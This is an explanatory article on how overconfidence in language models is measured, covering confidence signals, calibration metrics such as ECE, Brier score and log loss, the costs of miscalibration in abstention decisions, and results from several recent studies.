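# Calibration and overconfidence in language models: how the gap between confidence and accuracy is measured and what it costs

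## Confidence, accuracy and the gap between them

Calibration is the match between how sure a forecaster is and how often that forecaster turns out to be right. Someone who gives each of ten events an 80% chance, and then sees eight of them happen, is calibrated at that level. If only five happen, the forecaster was overconfident, and if all ten happen, underconfident. (Ten events prove little, though. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would see exactly eight come true only about three times in ten, so serious tests use hundreds or thousands.)

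The same check works on a language model, a program that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It requires a number between 0 and 1, called the model's confidence, that represents the model's probability of being right. Accuracy is the share of the model's answers that are right. The overconfidence gap is average confidence minus accuracy, so a model that averages 90% confidence and gets 70% of its answers right has a gap of 20 points.

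Calibration requires more than a zero average gap between confidence and accuracy. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives a condition that amounts to P(right | confidence = p) = p for every p. For example, 60% of the answers given with confidence 0.6 must be right. Suppose a model gives half its answers 90% confidence and the rest 50%, and gets 70% right in each half. Its average confidence equals its accuracy, but it is overconfident on the first half and underconfident on the second. Even perfectly calibrated confidence may not help pick out wrong answers. If a model gives every answer 70% confidence and gets 70% right, it is perfectly calibrated, but its right and wrong answers have the same confidence. Telling them apart requires discrimination, the tendency of right answers to get higher confidence than wrong ones.

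### Reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram shows how well calibrated a model is at each level of confidence. To draw one, a researcher sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on) and plots the share of right answers in each bin against the bin's average confidence. If calibration is perfect, every point falls on the diagonal. A point below the diagonal means that confidence exceeds accuracy in that bin, and Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) use this to identify overconfidence in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. The point's vertical distance from the diagonal is the bin's calibration error. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a handful of answers or thousands.

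The idea is older than neural networks. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, printed the same comparison as a table for 85 rain forecasts:

| Forecast probability of rain | Share of those occasions with rain |
|---|---|
| 0.00–0.19 | 0.07 |
| 0.20–0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.40–0.59 | 0.29 |
| 0.60–0.79 | 0.40 |
| 0.80–1.00 | 0.50 |

When the forecaster was nearly sure of rain, it rained half the time. In the second row, however, the forecaster was underconfident, because a 30% chance of rain is a 70% chance of dry weather, and it stayed dry 90% of the time then. Points below the diagonal mean overconfidence only when the horizontal axis shows confidence in one's own answer. When it shows the probability of an event, as it usually does in forecasting, the meaning is reversed in the left half of the plot.

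### History

Weather forecasters were the first to study this problem. Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, cited articles from 1906 and 1920 on weighting forecasts and on percentage forecasts of rain, and proposed the squared-error score now named after him. Later rain forecasts were well calibrated. According to *Communicating Uncertainty*, in Issues in Science and Technology, Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler found that it rains on 70% of the occasions given a 70% chance. In the 1970s, psychologists including Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found that people were generally more confident than accurate, especially on hard questions. In 2017, Guo and colleagues extended the subject to modern neural networks by comparing a small image classifier of a 1990s design, whose average confidence closely matched its accuracy, with a 110-layer network that was more accurate but far too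 confident. Some later image models were both highly accurate and well calibrated, as *VOLTA* (2026) recounts. For language models, the reference point is *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022). Working at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters, they found good calibration on multiple-choice questions in a suitable format, and better calibration in larger models.

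### Where the number comes from

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia and it wrongly answers "Sydney". There are at least five ways to measure the model's confidence in that answer, and they can give different results.

One way to measure a model's confidence is to read the **token probability**. At each step the model's output layer assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the researcher records the probability of the token that became the answer. This works most cleanly on multiple-choice questions, where the whole answer is a single letter. Kadavath and colleagues stress that the model must see the options first. Otherwise the probability is spread over different ways of writing the same answer ("Washington", "George Washington, the first US president"), and a low probability may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing rather than the fact. For longer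 answers researchers have to combine many token probabilities. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take their geometric mean, while *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (2026) includes the margin between the two most likely tokens among its measures. To avoid the phrasing problem, Kadavath and colleagues show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and record the probability of "True", which they call P(True).

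**Stated confidence** is simpler to measure because the researcher asks the model to write down a probability and takes it at face value. This requires no access to the model's internals, which many commercial systems don't provide. However, the numbers cluster at the top of the scale. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) collected 15,000 ratings on a 0–100 scale from five small Qwen2.5 models, and 13,121 of them were 90 or higher. Small changes in the request also change the number. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) kept the answers fixed and asked for confidence again with equivalent prompts. Confidence shifted by 0.04 to 0.08 on average, which moved 4% to 9% of answers across a cut-off of 0.8.

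To measure confidence by **sample agreement**, a researcher asks the same question several times with some randomness switched on. If six replies out of ten name Sydney, the confidence in that answer is 0.6. Ten replies take about ten times as much computation as one, and someone has to decide when differently worded replies count as the same. A more basic weakness is that a model can be consistently wrong. Meyer and colleagues gave 100 trivia questions to models from two families and drew three extra replies to each. One model made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra replies matched the wrong answer. The same happened in two of the other model's eight errors.

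The remaining two signals involve no explicit number. One is the **wording** of the answer, such as "I think it's Sydney" or "It's definitely Sydney". The other is which questions the model **chooses to answer** when it may decline. Answering shows only that the model's confidence is above some threshold, which depends on the consequences of a mistake.

### Why the signals disagree

The token probability of an answer depends on the text that precedes it. Kim and Kang took answers that five open models had already given on four question sets and changed only the text before each answer when measuring its probability. The probability averaged 0.149 when the answer followed the bare question and 0.732 when it followed the prompt that had originally produced it. The first measurement made the models look underconfident in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, while the second made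 them look overconfident in all 20. Anyone who uses token probability to report that a model is overconfident therefore needs to say what text preceded the answer.

Models generate their stated confidence as text, and it can be much higher than the token probability for the same answer. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found a difference of 25 to 60 points in the small models it examined. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) had models answer a question and rate their confidence before telling them that they could either show the answer to a fictitious user or reply "I don't know". Across four non-reasoning models and two sets of multiple-choice questions, the rating usually predicted this later choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Token probability, after rescaling, mostly predicted the two about equally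 well. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence is closer to a readiness to commit than to an estimate of correctness.

The small models tested by Ghosh and colleagues do not fit that account very well. They scored one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for a pass, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed 26.8% of the time when they had stated a confidence of 90 or more, and their ratings had almost no correlation with whether they answered. Perhaps the ratings were clustered so close to 100 that they varied too little to show a correlation. Either way, it would be a mistake to assume that a model acts on the confidence it reports.

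Studies disagree on whether agreement among samples or stated confidence better separates right answers from wrong ones. Ghosh and colleagues found that agreement among ten samples did so about twice as well as stated confidence. Meyer and colleagues found the reverse: stated confidence ranked a right answer above a wrong one about 95% of the time, while agreement among three samples did so less than 80% of the time. The two studies used different models, and Meyer and colleagues' comparison rests on only 17 errors and a very coarse three-sample scale. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on 50 hard science questions and concluded that none was reliable enough on its own to decide when a model should abstain.

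### When the model just sounds sure

Most users see a model's confidence only in its phrasing, never as a probability. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) tested how far that phrasing can be trusted. They gave 7,494 multiple-choice exam questions to GPT-4o and two Llama 3.1 models in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin. Each prompt contained ten worked examples, half phrased with certainty and half with doubt, to get the models to use such phrases in their replies. Human annotators then rated how certain GPT-4o's phrases sounded, and classifiers trained on those ratings rated the Llama replies.

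GPT-4o was wrong in 15.22% of its strongly worded answers, with rates of 11% in English and 18% in Mandarin. The larger Llama model was wrong in 39% of its strongly worded answers, and the smaller one in 49%.

GPT-4o's 15% error rate on strongly worded replies compares with 19% to 24% on all questions, depending on the language. Its strong phrases therefore carried some information, but much less than "I am 100% sure" suggests. The Llama models' wording carried next to none, since their accuracy was about the same whether they hedged or not. GPT-4o's use of strong phrases also varied by language. Four fifths of its Mandarin replies were strongly worded, against 42% in English, while most of its Japanese replies were hedged.

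Hedging in Japanese replies does not protect readers much. In a second experiment, bilingual participants saw the opening of a reply to a hard geography question and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up. They relied on strongly worded openings 79% of the time in Japanese and 66% in English, and were also more likely to disregard hedges in Japanese. Rathi and colleagues multiplied reliance by error rate to estimate how often a strongly worded GPT-4o answer is both wrong and relied on, which came to about 7% in English and 12% in Japanese. The estimate is rough because the error rates come from exam questions and the reliance rates from trivia. The models are also from 2024, and they used these phrases because the prompt asked them to. Without such prompting, models rarely indicate how certain they are, and people rely on plain answers even more than on emphatic ones.

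### Before, during and after

*Blind Spots* (2026) tests how well a model predicts its own success on tasks it carries out by typing commands into a computer. Before attempting a task, the model sees only the written instruction, with no access to the machine, and estimates its probability of success five times. The paper compares the average estimate with the share of repeated attempts that succeed, because the same model may succeed on one try and fail on the next.

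Partway through a task, a model has seen some of the evidence but still has work to do. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) has the model estimate, after every tool call (each time it runs a command or uses other software), how likely it is to succeed before it runs out of calls. A low estimate may therefore mean that the approach looks wrong or just that few calls remain.

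A model can estimate its confidence before it attempts a problem, or afterwards, when it has a specific answer to judge. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) uses a typical procedure for comparing the two. The model gives a probability, solves the problem with no mention of confidence, then sees the question and its own answer and gives a probability again. Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, made this comparison on nine question sets with models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The later estimate was better in nearly every setting, though usually not by much. It improved most in mathematics, presumably because working through a problem reveals difficulties that the question alone does not show, whereas recalling a fact involves little work to learn from. However, the later estimate comes too late to save the computation used in the attempt.

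### What counts as right

Measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy requires a rule for marking answers, and the rule changes with the task. When the set of labels is fixed, marking is easy because an answer either matches the key or doesn't. Michael and colleagues ask the model for a probability on every option and treat the most probable option as its answer, with partial credit for ties.

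Free-text answers are harder to mark. Kim and Kang normally accept an answer if it contains the reference answer or the reference answer contains it. When they required an exact match, accuracy fell by about 11 points on average. Confidence did not change, so measured overconfidence rose by the same amount.

In mathematics, the grader usually compares only the final number or expression with the solution and ignores the working. Here too, the errors can all be in the same direction. Ghosh and colleagues had people check 200 automatic grades and found five mistakes. In all five, a correct mathematical answer was marked wrong because of its formatting.

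A coding answer counts as correct if the program passes a set of tests, but the tests may miss a bug or reject an unusual but valid solution. For longer agent tasks, researchers must also decide how to score runs that crash. *Blind Spots* counts them as failures, whatever the cause.

A forecast can be checked only after the event happens or fails to happen. Brier's method then records a 1 if it happened or a 0 if it didn't, and compares that number with the forecast probability. A single dry day doesn't make a 70% forecast of rain right or wrong, so it takes a long run of such forecasts to show whether 70% was the right number.

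## How miscalibration is measured and turned into a cost

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, states 90% confidence every time and gets 60 right. The table shows its results on the common measures of calibration. The right-hand column shows the results for a model that gives the same answers but always states 60% confidence, the base rate (the share of answers that are right).

| Measure | Always states 90% | Always states 60% |
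|---|---|---|
| Overconfidence gap | 0.30 | 0 |
| Expected calibration error (ECE) | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Brier skill score | −0.375 | 0 |
| Log loss | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 0.5 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, take 60% as the model's true rate of success. (A real sample of 100 answers would leave about 10 points of doubt on either side.)

### Expected calibration error and its bins

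In the example the overconfidence gap is 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. Expected calibration error, or ECE, stops overconfidence and underconfidence from cancelling as easily as they do in the gap. It sorts answers into confidence bins and takes the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence in each:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and the other two terms are the bin's accuracy and average confidence. All 100 answers in the example fall into one bin, so the ECE is 0.30. A model that was 30 points underconfident would also have an ECE of 0.30, so readers need the gap or a reliability diagram as well to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

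The number of bins can change ECE a great deal. For the model described earlier that was 70% accurate at both 90% and 50% confidence, ECE is 0.20 with ten bins but zero with a single bin, because the two errors cancel. Too many bins inflate ECE. If every answer had its own bin, the accuracy in each bin would be either 0 or 1, and a perfectly calibrated model with confidence near 0.7 would get an ECE of about 0.42.

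Because stated confidence clusters on a few high values, a small change to the bins can move many answers from one bin to another. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's ECE on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, differed by up to about 13% between 10 and 20 bins. That would turn an ECE of 0.100 into 0.113, which could reverse the order of two similar models but would not make a badly calibrated one look good. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025) tried between 5 and 25 bins on exam questions in many languages. With ten or more bins, Llama 3's ECE outside English stayed between 22.8% and 23.3%. Its English answers were better calibrated at every bin count tested.

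*Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) chooses the number of bins from the data rather than arbitrarily, using a method that keeps adding bins for as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) explains that binning can still miss some forms of miscalibration, and that no estimator of the underlying squared error is reliable on finite samples without some assumption about the data.

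### Scores that reward the true probability

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. If it states 90% confidence on every answer, each right answer adds 0.01 and each wrong answer adds 0.81, so its average Brier score is (60 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.81) / 100 = 0.33. If it states 60% instead, the score is (60 × 0.16 + 40 × 0.36) / 100 = 0.24. Some papers use Brier's original definition, which adds up the squared errors for every possible outcome and so doubles the score when there are two outcomes.

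Log loss uses the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [yᵢ ln pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) ln(1 − pᵢ)]

Under log loss, an answer given with 90% confidence has a loss of 0.105 if it is right and 2.303 if it is wrong. A model that always states 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time therefore has an average loss of 0.98. If it stated 60% confidence instead, its average loss would fall to 0.67.

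Both are strictly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by reporting the true probability. For the Brier score this takes one line of algebra. If the true probability of being right is q and the model states p, its expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

The term q(1 − q) does not depend on the model's stated confidence p, while (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. In the example, q(1 − q) is 0.24 and (0.9 − 0.6)² is 0.09, so the score exceeds its value at p = q by the square of the gap. Log loss is also lowest at p = q, but its excess in the example is 0.31, which does not reduce to a simple square.

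Some reasonable-looking scores lack this property. One is the absolute difference between confidence and outcome. Under this score, a model that is right 60% of the time would have an expected error of 0.48 if it stated 60% confidence, but only 0.40 if it stated 100%. Training on the score would teach the model to overstate its confidence in such cases.

The Brier score and log loss differ most on confident mistakes. When confidence in a wrong answer rises from 90% to 99%, the Brier penalty rises from 0.81 to 0.98, close to its maximum of 1. The log penalty doubles, from 2.3 to 4.6, and has no upper limit. A single wrong answer at 100% makes the average log loss infinite, so evaluators have to cap confidence at, say, 99% or 99.9%. For models that often state 100%, the choice of cap can largely determine the score. Log loss, unlike the Brier score, is also tied to how fast a bettor's money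 grows.

### What goes into a Brier score

A Brier score can be high because confidence is wrong, because it fails to separate right answers from wrong ones, or because the outcomes are hard to predict. Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, writes the score as

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

For answers grouped by stated confidence, the Brier score equals miscalibration minus discrimination plus uncertainty. Miscalibration is the average squared distance between confidence and accuracy in each group, discrimination is the average squared distance between each group's accuracy and the overall accuracy a, and uncertainty is a(1 − a). The model that always states 90% and is right 60% of the time scores 0.09 − 0 + 0.24 = 0.33. Proper scores can be computed without bins, but splitting one into parts is useful only when several answers share a confidence value,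 according to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025). In practice, this usually requires binning the answers or fitting a rising curve from confidence to accuracy, as Resin does.

The uncertainty term can make a poorly calibrated model look good. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's Chinese answers had the worst ECE of any language, 41.9%, but nearly the best Brier score among the non-English languages. The model was wrong so often in Chinese that its failures were easy to predict, so low confidence was enough for a good Brier score. The paper advises against interpreting ECE or the Brier score when accuracy is no better than chance.

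To allow for the difficulty of the task, the Brier skill score compares a model with a constant forecast of the base rate:

Brier skill score = 1 − Brier score / [a(1 − a)]

In the example, the skill score is 1 − 0.33/0.24 = −0.375, so the model's forecasts are 37.5% worse than the constant forecast. A score of zero is harder to reach than it looks, because the constant forecast uses the base rate, which nobody knows until the answers have been marked.

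Resin also shows that judging a method by calibration error alone can hide a loss of accuracy. Gupta and Ramdas had recommended recalibrating image classifiers by replacing each class probability with the frequency observed in its bin, without rescaling the results to add up to one. Resin applied this method to seven classifiers on images in ten classes. Average miscalibration fell from 0.063 to 0.009 (on a scale multiplied by 100), but the Brier score rose from 0.78 to 1.83 and the share of misclassified images from about 5% to 11%, because the bins gave the same number to images that the original classifiers could tell apart. A smoothed version of the rising curve lowered miscalibration less, to 0.047, but kept all the discrimination and had the best Brier score. The recommended method's apparent gain in calibration also depended on checking one class at a time, and its calibration error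 was large when Resin judged the class probabilities together.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination without regard to calibration:

AUROC = P(p_right > p_wrong) + ½ P(p_right = p_wrong)

AUROC compares the confidence of a randomly chosen right answer with that of a randomly chosen wrong one. When every answer has the same confidence, every comparison is a tie and the AUROC is 0.5. Since only the order matters, a model that stated 99% for every right answer and 98% for every wrong one would score a perfect 1. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, therefore consider AUROC less useful for deployment than measures of calibration. That seems too harsh where a user can choose a cut-off from past results, because in this example a cut-off of 98.5% would separate the right answers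 from the wrong ones perfectly.

Some studies instead report the area under the accuracy–rejection curve. They discard the least confident answers step by step and average the accuracy of those that remain, so higher is better. The area under the risk–coverage curve averages error rates in the same way, so lower is better.

### What an ECE of zero can hide

Suppose a model states 75% confidence on each of 100 questions. It always gets 50 of them right, and gets each of the other 50 right half the time. Its accuracy is 75% on average, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. Yet a user who relied on the 75% would trust half the answers too little and the other half too much.

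The Brier score for this model is 0.1875. If it stated 100% on the easy questions and 50% on the hard ones, the score would fall to 0.125 and the AUROC would rise from 0.5 to 0.83. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2025) calls the 0.0625 difference in Brier score the grouping loss, which is the variance of the true probabilities among answers with the same stated confidence. Recalibration cannot reduce it, because it uses only the stated confidence and so gives all 100 answers the same new value.

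In the extreme case, a model that always states the base rate as its confidence can be perfectly calibrated but uninformative, according to *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026). A company with 100 tasks to assign would learn how many to expect the model to complete, but not which ones to give it.

Real models show the same cancelling of errors. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, built a predictor of whether answers by Qwen3-8B, a small open model, were correct. They had already calibrated it separately for each topic. Among computer-security questions where the predictor gave between 70% and 80%, its average confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%, an almost perfect match. They then split these answers by whether the model's written reasoning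 had considered several plausible options:

| Written reasoning | Mean confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 76.4% | 90.6% |

This is one illustrative case, and the larger of the two groups has only 53 answers, but the difference is too big to be explained by chance alone.

Fedorova and colleagues apply a stricter standard, multicalibration, which requires P(right | confidence = p, group = g) to be close to p for every group on a chosen list, where groups may overlap. Their algorithm finds the group and confidence level where the error matters most, replaces the confidence there with the observed accuracy, and repeats until the remaining errors are small. On MMLU questions, the Brier score was 0.233 before correction, 0.137 after ordinary calibration, 0.127 after calibration by topic, and 0.112 after they added groups based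 on the written reasoning. Across four question sets, adding the reasoning groups to the topics lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

Multicalibration only ensures calibration for groups specified in advance. It also requires answers marked right or wrong on the kind of questions the model will face, because a predictor fitted to trivia questions may be poorly calibrated on political ones.

### Open-ended answers

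Every formula so far uses the model's confidence in each answer and whether that answer was correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that most current benchmarks could supply both, and that the main obstacle to reporting calibration is habit. They checked the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

Open-ended writing is harder to assess, because many different texts may be acceptable and a text can be partly right. If a biography contains 20 claims, each with a 90% chance of being true, and the errors are independent, the chance that the whole biography is correct is only about 12%. A confidence of 90% would then be accurate for a single claim but far too high for the whole biography.

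*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) argues that metrics inherited from classification, such as ECE, are increasingly insufficient for models that also write, simulate and act. Some of the failures it covers involve no stated confidence. GPT-4o may answer 7 more than 60% of the time when asked for a random number between 1 and 10. A model told that a coin lands heads 70% of the time can repeat that figure and still fail to produce heads at that rate. Models also tend to give a narrow range of the valid answers when asked for stories or recommendations. An agent, a model that carries out a task over many steps, must repeatedly judge whether to continue alone, look something up or ask for help. An ECE computed on final answers would not show at which step that judgement went wrong.

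Hu and colleagues suggest grouping answers that mean the same thing, checking long responses claim by claim, and comparing a model's repeated outputs with the distribution they should follow. For agents, they want benchmarks to report how well confidence matches the final outcome, but they leave open how to define calibration for intermediate steps.

Hu and colleagues are right that ECE misses these failures, but it is less clear that one concept should cover them all. The prompt specifies how often the coin should land heads, whereas someone has to decide how varied a set of stories should be, and counting right and wrong answers can't settle that. They consider the objection that these are separate problems with separate causes, and reply that all of them reflect a model's inability to represent its own uncertainty. However, they also describe their framework as diagnostic rather than causal,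 so a shared cause remains unproven. The ordinary formulas still work for any task with a clear test of success, even one that takes an agent hundreds of steps.

### When overconfidence costs points

Calibration measures are in units of probability, and turning them into a cost requires payoffs. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses λ (lambda) points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the true probability of being right is q, the expected payoff from answering is

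q − λ(1 − q) = (1 + λ)q − λ

This is positive when q is greater than the answer threshold, λ/(1 + λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives the same rule. If the penalty for a mistake equals the reward for a right answer, the threshold is 50%. If the penalty is four times the reward, the threshold is 80%.

Now let the model from the opening example act on its stated 90%, when it is really right 60% of the time:

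| λ | Answer threshold | What the model does | Points per question | Best possible at 60% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | Answers | +0.2 | +0.2 | 0 |
| 2 | 67% | Answers | −0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 80% | Answers | −1.0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 89% | Answers | −2.6 | 0 | 2.6 |
| 19 | 95% | Abstains | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At λ = 4 the model gains 60 points and loses 160, a net loss of 1.0 point per question, while abstaining would have lost nothing. At λ = 1 the same 30-percentage-point gap does no harm, because answering is the right choice at both 60% and 90%. The gap does harm only when the threshold falls between the true probability and the stated one, which here means a λ between 1.5 and 9. Within that range the loss grows with λ to almost 3 points per question. Above it, the model abstains and loses nothing, because even its inflated confidence is below the threshold.

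Underconfidence can also lower a model's score. A model that stated 60% confidence but was right 90% of the time would abstain at λ = 4 and miss an average of half a point per question.

Regret is the payoff lost compared with the best available decision. Perez-Lebel and colleagues give a general formula, which for these payoffs becomes

Regret = (1 + λ) × |q − λ/(1 + λ)| if the decision is wrong, and 0 otherwise

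At λ = 4 that is 5 × |0.6 − 0.8| = 1.0, as in the table.

Studies put these payoffs on different scales. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) sets a threshold t and deducts t/(1 − t) for an error, which equals λ. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) awards 1 − t for a right answer and −t for a wrong one. The best decisions are the same on both scales, but the second divides every payoff by 1 + λ, so the loss of 1.0 at λ = 4 becomes 0.2.

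ECE alone cannot predict the loss from any particular decision. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, give the example of a forecaster who predicts a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the rest, when the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The ECE is 0.2, but someone who takes an umbrella whenever the forecast is above 50% would make the same choices with corrected forecasts, so the miscalibration causes that person no loss.

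For decisions with payoffs between 0 and 1, Hu and Wu show that the largest possible loss from miscalibration lies between the square of the ECE and twice the ECE. An ECE of 0.30 therefore means a worst-case loss between 0.09 and 0.60. According to *Smooth Calibration and Decision Making* (2025), a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no decision-maker who trusts it could gain by consistently swapping one action for another, whatever the payoffs.

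### Averaging over thresholds

Developers often don't know how much a mistake will harm their users. One solution is to average the loss over many thresholds, as proper scoring rules do. At each threshold t, the loss is t for accepting a wrong answer and 1 − t for rejecting a right one. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* gives the general form, in which a proper score is a weighted total of these losses over all thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally. Log loss weights them by 1/[t(1 − t)], which puts more weight on thresholds near 0 and 1.

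In the opening example, the overconfident model loses t − 0.6 on this scale at every threshold t between 0.6 and 0.9, and nothing elsewhere. Plotted against t, the loss is a triangle with a base and height of 0.3. Its area, the average loss over thresholds from 0 to 1, is 0.045, which is half the model's excess Brier score of 0.09. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) equates the Brier score with this average, but the costs it defines give half the score. The factor of two doesn't change how models rank.

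Accuracy corresponds to a single threshold of 50%, where both kinds of mistake carry the same penalty. Flores and colleagues used a language model to review 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the conferences, more than half the papers they analysed reported accuracy, while fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. Medical statisticians have long complained that the Brier score averages over penalties no doctor would consider plausible, so Flores and colleagues propose averaging only over a realistic range. If the penalty for an error is between one and four times the reward for a right answer, the thresholds range from 50% to 80%.

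*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) averages over thresholds differently. It keeps the reward for a right answer at 1 and raises the penalty for a wrong one with the threshold, as in the table above. If every threshold is equally likely, a right answer at confidence p scores p, and a wrong one scores p + ln(1 − p). The expected score is highest when the model reports its true probability. A model that is right 60% of the time averages −0.02 if it always states 90%, slightly worse than never answering, and 0.23 if it states 60%.

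This score picks up extreme mistakes that ECE mostly misses. Wu and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium on short factual questions and found ECEs of 68.1% and 68.8%. The two models also ranked their answers by confidence almost equally well. Yet Llama scored −2.97 and Mistral −1.26, because Llama gave more of its wrong answers a confidence close to 100%. The score for a wrong answer drops from −1.4 at 90% confidence to −3.6 at 99%.

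The severity comes partly from treating all thresholds as equally likely. In a tenth of the cases averaged, the penalty for a wrong answer is more than nine times the reward for a right one. That assumption may suit medicine but is odd for a trivia quiz.

### Regret by the model's own confidence

The regret formula above uses q, the true probability of being right. Wang and colleagues use the same formula with the model's stated confidence in place of q. The results can be opposite, as with the model that states 90% and is right 60% of the time, at λ = 4:

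| Decision | Regret by stated confidence | Regret by true probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 0 | 1.0 |
| Abstains | 0.5 | 0 |

Answering is consistent with the model's stated 90% but loses a point per question, so abstaining is the better decision even though it contradicts the stated confidence. Regret by stated confidence therefore measures whether a model acts on the number it reports, not how many points it loses through overconfidence, and a researcher can calculate it without marking any answers. In Wang and colleagues' experiments with penalties on very hard academic questions, the model with the lowest such regret at high penalties also stated the highest average confidence, 93.5%, and lost points heavily.

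Regret by true probability is hard to measure because nobody can observe the probability that a single answer is correct. Researchers usually estimate that probability from the accuracy of all answers with similar confidence. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting figure calibration regret. A developer can remove it by recalibrating the model or, if accuracy rises steadily with confidence, by moving the cut-off. A user who knows that this model is right 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence can ignore those answers at λ = 4.

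Grouping regret is the further loss from treating different questions alike. The model that states 75% on every question has no calibration regret at λ = 4, because 75% is below the 80% threshold and the model correctly abstains based on that number. But half of the 100 questions were ones it would always have got right. Answering only those would have earned 50 points, an average of half a point across all 100 questions, but identifying them requires information about individual questions that the stated confidence does not contain.

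## Multiple-choice and true-or-false questions: a preregistered study of eleven models

Overconfidence is simplest to measure with multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Michael and colleagues gave eleven models from 2024 and 2025 four sets of these questions and two sets of other kinds. They preregistered the study, committing in advance to the analyses they would run and report, which makes it harder to search for a striking result afterwards.

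Developers market five of the models as reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The other six are chat models: DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 3 and two sizes of Llama 3.1. On most question sets, a model wrote a short explanation, chose an answer and stated its confidence, giving a separate probability for each option if there were several.

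Michael and colleagues computed ECE with ten equal bins plus an eleventh for answers given with exactly 100% confidence. The eleventh bin keeps calibration errors at 100% from cancelling out those just below it.

Across all the questions, the models stated 88% confidence on average and got 79% right. The gap varied widely between sets. The table averages the eleven models' results on each one:

| Question set | Task | Questions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) |
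|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT-AR | Logic puzzles, five options | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 |
| HaluEval | Judging a supplied answer | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 |
| BoolQ | True-or-false trivia | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 |
| LifeEval | Guessing an age at death | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 |
| SciQ | Science questions, four options | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 |
| SAT-EN | Reading comprehension, four options | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 |

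(Weighted by the number of questions, these rows average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the published averages, but the gap is the same nine points.)

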